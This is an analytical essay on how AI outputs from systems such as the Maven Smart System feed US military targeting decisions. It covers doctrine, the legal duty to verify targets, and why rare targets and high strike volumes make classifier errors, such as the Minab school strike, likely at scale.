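# Verifying AI Outputs in Military Intelligence and the Limits of Precision at Massive Scale

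## How AI outputs reach military decisions

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the imagery, intercepted communications and reports they collect, and to suggest what to attack. The software is usually a decision-support system, which gathers and analyses data and proposes options, while a person formally decides. An AI output is anything the software produces for intelligence use, from a box drawn around a truck in a satellite photograph to a ranked list of aircraft that could bomb the truck.

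The US military has used AI outputs in its decisions for about a decade, and in 2026 the practice reached a very large scale. The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. In its first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's AI chief put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). People must therefore decide hundreds of times a day whether to believe what the software shows them, and verification, which means checking a specific output against evidence before anyone acts on it, has to fit into whatever time is left. Even a strike that hits exactly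 what the planners intended may do nothing to advance the purpose of the war, which is a separate problem.

### One output, from sensor to strike

Suppose a satellite or drone photographs a mobile missile launcher beside a warehouse. The image enters Maven, which US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed from 179 data sources in 2024. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise kinds of object in images, finds a shape that resembles a launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. At this stage, the output gives only the object's type, its location and the time of the photograph.

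The platform then shows the detection alongside other data on a single map, a step known as fusion. Radar returns, intercepted signals and documents may support or contradict the label. Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. With the data on one screen, an analyst looks at the box and confirms or rejects the label.

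Confirming that an object is a launcher does not make it a target. US doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary", and ties its importance to what striking it would contribute to the commander's objectives. A camera records an object's shape, size and heat, but the doctrine describes function as often difficult to discern. Staff establish it during target development, when they identify a possible target, describe it and check it. They open an electronic folder, record what the object does and who depends on it, and choose the point a weapon should hit. They must also consult the no-strike list, which names protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites.

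Several more people handle the folder before a strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes the steps at Central Command. A "weaponeer" matches the target with an available munition. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike. Planners turn the database of targets into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into tasking orders for units. The commander decides whether to approve a strike, except that some politically sensitive targets go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

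Maven puts much of this on one screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects on the same video feeds. Each step relies on the records from earlier steps, so a wrong database entry can pass through weapon choice, legal advice and approval, as apparently happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

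### Four kinds of output

AI systems produce different kinds of output, which need different kinds of checking. The last column shows who usually reads each kind, though practice varies between headquarters.

| Output | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A type of object, a place and a time | Imagery analysts and operators, who accept or reject the label |
| Score | A number or rank for how likely a person or place is to be a target | Intelligence staff who build target lists |
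| Written summary | An answer or a report drawn from many documents or detections | Analysts and planning staff, sometimes commanders |
| Recommended action | A proposed strike, weapon or course of action, often one of several in ranked order | Targeting staff and the commander who approves |

A detection is the easiest AI output to check, because a trained person can look at the same picture. A score assigned to a person is harder to check because a reviewer has nothing comparable to look at. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. A recommended action combines a factual claim, that the target is there and matches its label, with a judgement that hitting it is worthwhile.

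The output of one AI system often becomes the input to another. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. An officer who reads the resulting text is two steps removed from the imagery and no longer sees each detection as a box on an image, where a false one could be rejected.

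The outputs are also less strictly divided among different readers than they used to be. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven gives a "single-pane-of-glass" to everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the President (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

### The targeting cycle

US forces organise all this work in a joint targeting cycle, "joint" meaning that it covers more than one armed service. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases:

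1. **Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The commander states what the operation is for, sets priorities among targets and says who may approve what.
2. **Target development and prioritization.** Staff study the adversary's systems, such as an air-defence network or a fuel supply, pick out individual targets within them, build the folders and rank the results.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Staff match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
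4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The command allots forces, sensors and weapons to the approved targets.
5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan the strikes in detail and carry them out.
6. **Combat assessment.** Staff judge what the strikes did and whether to strike again.

The phases overlap and need not run in strict order. Maven's core functions, as Defense One lists them, are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing damage, which places it mainly in the second, third and last phases. People set the objectives, and the doctrine calls understanding those objectives the most important activity in targeting. It warned staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets" before such lists could be produced in bulk.

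The second phase includes two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command review whether staff have characterised a target correctly. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validation is compulsory, but vetting is optional, and the doctrine advises against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies' capacity. So the US military was already limiting outside review of its targets in 2018, well before one platform helped it strike 1,000 targets in a day.

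The doctrine also distinguishes targets by when staff find and plan them. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. Some have a scheduled strike time, while others are on call, meaning that staff have planned the action but not set a time. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff find, or that become urgent, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. These may be known targets that nobody had selected for that day or targets that nobody expected to find. The launcher beside the warehouse is probably an unexpected target, and staff would take it through a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

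The same general standards of diligence apply to deliberate and dynamic targets, but according to the doctrine, staff might describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. The typical weaknesses therefore differ. Parts of a deliberate target's thick folder may be years old, while a dynamic target has recent imagery but a thin folder.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved Cukor's plan to apply AI to drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching video feeds for small anomalies, according to Stanley, and much footage went unwatched. Satellites made the backlog worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

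The early results were poor. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, recounts that Work gave his approval after a demonstration that the team had paid a startup $120,000 for, in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. By the end of 2017 the team had algorithms running in Somalia, where the special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Even after the operators came to accept the tool, its detections were wrong more than half the time. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then built most of the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which is what people now usually mean by "Maven".

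The war in Ukraine was Maven's first large test. From the spring of 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. Each gave a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location for something they might strike. The corps sent 70 of these on some days and 267 on its record day. NATO acquired its own version of the platform in the spring of 2025. Ukraine also runs its own system, Delta, which gathers battlefield data on a shared map. Much less is public about China. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in the mind of your enemy.

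Maven had more than 20,000 users in the US military in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Maven uses two kinds of AI. Computer vision finds and labels objects, and can count the vehicles or people in an image. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question the data in ordinary language, work through uploaded documents and look for patterns across many detections. Accounts differ on how closely the language model is involved in choosing targets. Defense One describes Claude, the model that Maven used at the start of the Iran war, as an add-on that simplified the operator's work and made no direct targeting recommendations. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American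 that it sat "on top" of existing software and could not launch a weapon. Batir, however, said that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot with no connection to any weapon can still influence the options a commander considers.

Maven no longer uses Claude. Claude's maker, Anthropic, refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. By September 2026, Maven had run on other models for "months", according to the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight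 models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Most of the public evidence on what Maven achieves concerns speed and staffing. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, the 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the cell matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the Iraq war that began in 2003, which had a staff of more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a real war. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but the figures it offers are for pace and headcount, which do not measure rigour.

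According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. An anonymous official told her that computer vision increased targeting speed tenfold and that language models then increased it another fivefold. Both sets of figures come through Manson's reporting, so their agreement adds little support. The word "process" is also vague. The 5,000 figure is roughly fifteen times the average number of targets US forces struck per day in Iran, so processing a target must usually mean something short of striking it.

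Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. That would give each strike about 14 seconds of the person's attention. Sankar was speaking for the company that sells the software, and he insisted in the same interview that AI is not picking the targets.

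## What counts as verifying an AI output

Verifying an AI output means checking that specific output against evidence before anyone acts on it. The evidence has to come from outside the output and be able to show that the output is wrong. An analyst who accepts a box marked "launcher" without studying the image underneath has confirmed the output but not verified it. The check also has to finish while there is still time to call off a strike.

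Official documents use "verification" and "validation" for things other than checking whether an AI output is true. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets rules for autonomous weapons, uses "verification and validation" to mean engineering tests of hardware and software. In US targeting doctrine, "validation" means assessing whether a strike would be useful and lawful. So a target can be called "validated", and come from "verified" software, even if nobody has checked whether the output that started the process was true.

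### Testing, explanation, legal review and approval

Testing measures how often a system is right across many cases. In 2024, Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). An analyst who knows those figures has good reason to look closely at any detection in a snowy image, but cannot determine from them whether the object in a particular image is a tank.

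An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines satellite, radar and social media data. By the company's account, users can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. The answer may be useful, but it comes from the same software and much the same data as the output. If a database entry is ten years out of date, a fluent explanation will repeat the outdated fact. An explanation helps with verification mainly when it names the sources and their dates, so that a person can check them.

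In a legal review, a military lawyer considers whether the law permits a strike, given the facts in the target folder. CBS News reports that lawyers review the compiled intelligence when the US prepares deliberate strikes. They seldom have independent information about the target, so their advice can be correct for the facts they are given and still support a strike on the wrong building. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, concludes that a legal review based on outdated classification data would not have revealed the error.

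Approval is the authorised decision to act. A commander can approve a strike on an unverified target or refuse one on a thoroughly verified target. A signature shows who took responsibility, but it is weak evidence that anyone verified the target.

### Five questions inside one label

In a hypothetical case, software labels a long three-storey building in a port town "naval barracks". Anyone who acts on this single label is relying on the answers to five questions, and each answer needs its own evidence.

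| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What staff could find in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object there? | A recent image and correct coordinates | This morning's satellite image shows the building at the stated place |
| Is it what the label says? | Layout, surroundings, signals, reports on what people do inside | It stands beside a naval pier, and a 2016 report describes sailors' dormitories |
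| Is that still true today? | Dated evidence of recent use | A local newspaper reported in 2021 that the navy had moved down the coast |
| Who else is present? | Observation at different hours, local knowledge | Dock workers and their families now rent the rooms, and most are home at night |
| Is it a lawful target? | All of the above, and a legal judgement | No |

The output passes the first question easily. It also passes the second if the reviewer reads "naval barracks" as describing what the navy built the place for. It fails the third, but an imagery analyst could honestly miss this because the roof, walls and pier have not changed since the sailors left. The analyst needs a different kind of source, in this case a newspaper, rather than more time with the same picture.

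If the navy had instead stayed but lent the ground floor to a clinic on weekday mornings, the label would be correct and current, but a strike that looked simple would threaten patients. Planners would have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military gain, and might choose to attack at night or choose another target. Even a database that labels every building correctly could lack this information, because it doesn't record who is inside at a given time.

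Current AI tools help most with the first two questions. A computer-vision model can find a building and compare its shape with known barracks in seconds. The second question also covers what people do inside the building, which is harder to determine. US doctrine defines a target by its function, so staff cannot skip this part. NATO's joint targeting doctrine defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group that a capability could affect, and the United States entered a formal reservation on this point.

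For people, the second question has two parts, who someone is and what they do in the war. Wood and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a company that offered Ukraine a facial recognition system and claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. They note that the system's overall reliability remains unclear. Even a correct match establishes only identity, so the user still needs evidence of the person's role. Wood and colleagues also argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. This is also true of checks, since a procedure that catches objects wrongly identified as trucks may not catch people wrongly identified as militants.

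The third question is apparently where the Minab strike went wrong, because the school building had once belonged to a naval base.

### Vetting and validation

The US military's procedure covers several of these questions in a different order and under different names. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a series of lists. Staff first nominate an object or person that meets basic criteria. Once they have gathered enough further information and the entry meets the command's quality standards, it moves to a list of candidate targets. A board or similar body then validates it, and it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if restrictions apply (a ban on cluster munitions, for instance). Units nominate targets from those two lists for a given period, and the commander approves a ranked list of what to strike.

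Vetting by outside intelligence agencies is the step closest to verification. The doctrine reserves it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both military and civilian uses. The agencies' replies do not limit the commander's authority to strike. They are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, and the doctrine states that they do not reduce the risk or make the agencies share it.

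Saving outside review for doubtful cases is a sensible use of scarce analysts, but it only works if somebody already has a doubt. The invented barracks stands next to a naval pier and has been listed in the records as naval for years, so a commander would have little reason to send it for vetting. Confident errors are therefore the most likely to escape review, and an AI output that shows only a label looks confident by default.

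Validation deals with the fifth question, but the board works largely from the target folder, so any errors in the folder carry over into its answer. That answer can also become outdated. Under the doctrine, intelligence agencies should therefore have another opportunity to raise concerns before the commander decides, especially if a target has been on the list for a long time. Just Security interprets the doctrine's legal appendix as going further, by requiring targeting officers to use current data from all sources and barring them from simply accepting the coding in a database.

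The written rules are fairly demanding. In a separate 230-page manual, *Target Development Standards*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a sample checklist for developing a target. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's bold-type warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies".

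It is uncertain whether these rules still apply in full. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised in Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The department did not publish the doctrine. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on the technology company blog SoftwareSeni, says that the new text has commanders supervise AI-generated recommendations and veto them, sometimes within seconds, instead of approving each engagement beforehand. This account is second-hand and the source is weak, but if it is right, there would be almost no time to ask the third and fourth questions unless staff had asked them earlier.

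### What intelligence analysts owe their readers

Analysts in the US intelligence agencies work under a separate standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). It sets out nine rules of tradecraft, and several fit AI outputs well, though it never mentions AI.

The first rule is that analysts should describe the sources behind a judgement and how good they are, including possible deception by the adversary and the "age and continued currency of information". A companion directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements*, separates the age of the information from the publication date of the source. This distinction matters a great deal for databases, where a record that an officer opens today may contain a fact from 2016.

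The second rule concerns uncertainty. Analysts must express probability with fixed terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 99 percent, so it has no term for certainty. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable the event is, from confidence, which is how solid the basis for that estimate is. The directive forbids putting both in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

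Two more rules require analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and to consider alternative explanations. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state the assumption and say what follows if it is false. Alternatives matter most when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have large consequences, such as a strike on a building full of families.

In the invented example, the standard would replace the label "naval barracks" with an assessment like the following. The building was very likely naval barracks in 2016, based on its position and one human report. The judgement that it is still barracks assumes that its use has not changed, which no source after 2016 supports. The main alternative is that the navy has left. Sailors entering the building this week would be evidence against that, and a civilian rental notice would be evidence for it. An officer can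 tell what to check next from this assessment, but not from the label alone.

The directive has weaknesses even for human analysis. It never defines the levels of confidence, and the National Intelligence University describes implementation as a struggle, with agencies using the term inconsistently. It also lets analysts apply the standards to suit a product's purpose and timeline, so sourcing can be thin when time is short. Its scope is a bigger problem for AI outputs, because it governs "analytic products" and it is unclear whether a box on a map or a score beside a name is one. The standards apply to a report that draws on a detection, but they may never apply to a detection that goes straight into a target folder.

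### The legal duty to verify

The law of war contains its own duty to verify, set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security explains that the treaty's definition of a military objective and its rules on precautions reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

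Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The article opens with a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout planning and execution.

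Article 52 defines what they are verifying. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". That last phrase makes the third question, whether the label is still true today, part of the legal test, so a building is not a military objective merely because it was once a barracks.

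Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether something normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. (Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people.) Article 52(3) gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough. Like vetting, the presumption also depends on somebody having the doubt. Software can remove doubt without adding evidence if it displays a label without its date or its alternatives. In the invented case, the screen reads "naval barracks", so an officer may never think of the building as a home.

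The US position puts more weight on the attacker's state of mind. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained the presumption of civilian status, but in July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to Just Security, the US view is that an attack meets the obligation if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. On a stricter reading, hitting a civilian object violates the rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed.

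A good argument for the US approach is that commanders can only act on the information they have. The dispute is then about what counts as "reasonable". Just Security points out that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful. Whether an officer may reasonably rely on an AI output seems to depend on how often such outputs are wrong, how old the underlying data are and how easily someone could have checked. On the Minab strike, Just Security finds it hard to reconcile "everything feasible" with the use of years-old data about a fixed site whose civilian use was visible in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* goes further and calls the strike a violation of the laws of war. Both rely on press accounts of a preliminary military inquiry.

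### Whether faster tools require more checking

One argument holds that AI raises the legal standard for the armies that have it, because what is "feasible" depends on the tools available. A 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons, to which the United States belongs, describes feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the humanitarian and military circumstances. When comparing an old record with a new image meant carrying printouts between terminals, an officer with forty targets could fairly say there was no time. If the same comparison now takes a few seconds on one screen, the officer can no longer fairly say that. On this argument, an army with Maven has a duty to check more than an army with paper maps does.

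The reply is that feasibility depends on time and circumstances, and AI changes those too. The adversary also moves faster. A missile launcher that will fire in four minutes allows about four minutes of checking, however good the software is. Faster tools also don't speed up every kind of check. They can retrieve a recent image of the invented barracks, but they cannot make a source in the town answer the telephone. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already be moving faster than people can authenticate it.

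The reply is convincing for the launcher but much less so for the barracks, which will still be there tomorrow. For fixed targets, the attacker usually sets the pace. A staff that has seconds per target because it decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day is in a different position from a crew that has seconds because it is under fire. The treaty does not explicitly make this distinction, but the duty of constant care supports it, since that duty covers planning as well as approval, and planning includes deciding how many targets to strike and how many people will check them.

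According to planning figures from Palantir's technology chief, 50 people used to need two weeks for 1,000 strikes. If those two weeks were ten eight-hour days, the old method took roughly 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike. A command that put one-tenth of the saved hours into checking would have about 24 minutes for each target, instead of 14 seconds. These are a vendor's figures about planning, and trained analysts are not interchangeable with planners, so the real number could be quite different. Still, if the savings are anywhere near that size, commands lack time to check fixed targets largely because they use the saved time to work on more targets.

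So the argument from faster tools seems right in a limited form. If a quick check would probably expose the error, an army that owns the tool has to use it or have a good reason not to. This doesn't mean that every target needs every possible check.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, takes a compatible view. Its study of customary law lists target verification as a rule that binds every party to a conflict. In a 2019 position paper on AI, the ICRC accepted that decision-support tools could help people comply with the law by gathering and analysing more information faster, but warned that over-reliance on them could lead to worse decisions and greater danger for civilians. It holds that people bear the legal duties and that AI should support their judgement, not replace it. Armies can therefore use AI for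 checking, but a commander could not satisfy Article 57 by pointing to the software's answer.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 applies

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, barely addresses the AI systems used in military intelligence, though it is the best-known US policy on military AI and people often cite it as the rule that keeps humans in control. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It expressly excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, that exclusion covers software that proposes a target and leaves the decision to a person.

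A Department of Defense directive requires that the weapons it covers allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and operators must have an interface they can readily understand. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A drone that picks its own target therefore faces requirements that a program listing a thousand buildings for bombing does not, at least under this directive.

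Some policy does cover decision-support software. The directive reproduces the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, which are worded to apply to the department's AI in general. They call for judgement and care, and for auditable methods and data. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, quotes similar phrases from allies, including "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's. None of this language specifies which questions an officer should answer about a particular output, or what to do when the evidence is four years old.

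The directive may be changing. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The revision was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions instead of a new framework.

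CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the revision should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the existing definition depends on whether a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and that software directing drones could do this as well as any drone. The reasoning holds for software that gives the order to fire. But CSIS's proposed definition keeps the same test, so a tool that only recommends targets would arguably stay outside it if a person clicks to approve, even if the click takes two seconds and involves no checking.

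The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change". A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

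Clark also pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, and their disagreements act as a check even when no rule requires one. Definitions of autonomy tend to miss this. A planner who knows the port, for example, might remember that the navy moved out. When software replaces several planners, that informal check disappears, and someone has to add a deliberate one. The House provision would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for such software, but the Pentagon would decide whether those guidelines require anyone to check individual outputs.

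## What precision measures, and how errors grow with scale

The amount of checking AI outputs need depends first on how often they are wrong. Military spokespeople often describe strikes as precise, but "precision" has two meanings in targeting, and the more familiar one concerns only the weapon.

### Accurate weapons and wrong targets

Weapon accuracy is how close a munition lands to its aim point. Engineers usually express it as circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half of the munitions land. It doesn't measure whether the aim point was the right target. A guided bomb with a circular error probable of five metres is equally accurate whether it is aimed at a rocket store or a bakery.

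A classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags as targets that really are targets. If software marks 100 buildings as rocket stores and 80 of them contain rockets, its precision is 80 percent. A more accurate bomb cannot raise that figure, but it makes a direct hit on the other 20 buildings more likely.

The guided share of munitions rose from 8 percent for US forces in the 1991 Gulf War to 29 percent for NATO over Kosovo and 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*. They also note that precision strikes in the Iraq war failed to kill the senior Iraqi leaders they targeted and killed more than 100 bystanders. They compare this precision to that of a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but runs three hours behind.

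A strike on a person can also go wrong because the person is not there, even when the label is right and the weapon works. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the intended target was not in the house.

Suppose the label is right 90 percent of the time, the person is at the stated place 90 percent of the time, and the weapon hits its aim point 95 percent of the time. If the three failures are unrelated, these chances multiply, and about 77 percent of strikes hit the intended person. Improving the weapon's accuracy to 99 percent raises that share to only 80 percent, while improving the label's accuracy to 99 percent raises it to about 85 percent.

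### Four measures of a detection system

A system that flags targets can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive (TP) is a real target that it flags, and a false positive (FP) is something harmless that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a real target that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is something harmless that it leaves alone. Four standard measures are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

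| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | What share of the flagged items are real targets? |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | What share of the real targets did the system flag? |
| False-positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | What share of the harmless items did the system flag? |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) ÷ all items | How common are real targets among everything examined? |

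Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Precision starts from the list of flagged items, which is what an officer sees. The false-positive rate starts from all the harmless things in the area, which nobody sees listed. One formula connects all four measures:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

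The base rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the precision formula, and it depends on the place being searched. The same software can therefore produce a list with high precision in one place and very low precision in another.

### Why rare targets bring mostly false alarms

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 objects in satellite images, and 1,000 of them are missile launchers. The rest are lorries, sheds, water tanks and other harmless objects. The system has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which would be impressive for real imagery.

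The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 launchers and 9,990, or 1 percent, of the 999,000 harmless objects. The list therefore has 10,940 entries, of which 950 are launchers, so classifier precision is about 8.7 percent.

The vendor could still truthfully advertise the system as 99 percent accurate. "Accuracy" in machine learning is usually the share of all decisions that are correct, and this system is correct on 989,960 of the million objects. Software that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent. An officer therefore cannot tell from a single test score what share of a list is real. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports scores of this kind, 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts.

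The next table keeps the software the same and changes only how common launchers are.

| Launchers per million objects | Classifier precision |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

The base rate at a missile base might be close to the one in the first row, and the base rate across a whole country close to the one in the last. The base rate can also change during a war. If an air force destroys 900 of the 1,000 launchers in the first two weeks, and the enemy brings in no more, the results drop from those in the third row to those in the fourth, though the software is unchanged. Staff who learned to trust it in the first days would be using a much worse list by the third week.

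Checking helps a lot. Suppose a first check keeps 95 percent of the real launchers on the list and removes 95 percent of the false ones, and a second check does equally well on what remains.

| Stage | Real launchers left | False entries left | Classifier precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 95% |
| After one check | about 903 | about 500 | 64% | 90% |
| After a second, independent check | about 857 | about 25 | 97% | 86% |

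After one fairly good check, more than a third of the list is still wrong. A second check makes the list usable only if it is independent, because a reviewer who looks at the same ambiguous image may accept the same 500 false entries.

Each check also discards some real launchers. By the end, 143 of the original 1,000 are missing from the list, 50 because the software never flagged them and about 93 because a check wrongly rejected them. All 143 can still fire, so a commander whose troops are in range has a serious reason to object to a second check, especially where a missed target can kill people within minutes.

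### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a target. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Lowering it does the opposite. For the launcher search, three settings might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Real launchers flagged | False entries | Classifier precision |
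|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one adds 40 launchers and 39,960 false entries, so only one in every thousand new entries is a launcher. The precision of a whole list is an average, so it overstates the quality of the entries that scored just above the threshold. A precision figure also applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

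The right threshold depends on how the flags are used. A low threshold wastes some fuel if a flag only sends a drone to take another photograph, but it kills people uninvolved in the war if a flag leads to the bombing of a house with little further checking. Choosing the threshold is therefore a decision about whom to put at risk, though it may appear in the software as just a number in a settings menu.

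### What volume does to errors and review time

There is no published figure for the share of the roughly 13,000 US targets in Iran that were wrong. Even if 99 percent had been correct, 130 would have been wrong. At 95 percent, 650 would have been.

If each target has a 99 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, a command that strikes 100 targets has about a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong one. For 500 targets, the chance is above 99 percent. A planner can therefore be right that each strike is very probably correct, even though the campaign is almost certain to hit a wrong target, such as a school, a clinic or somebody's home.

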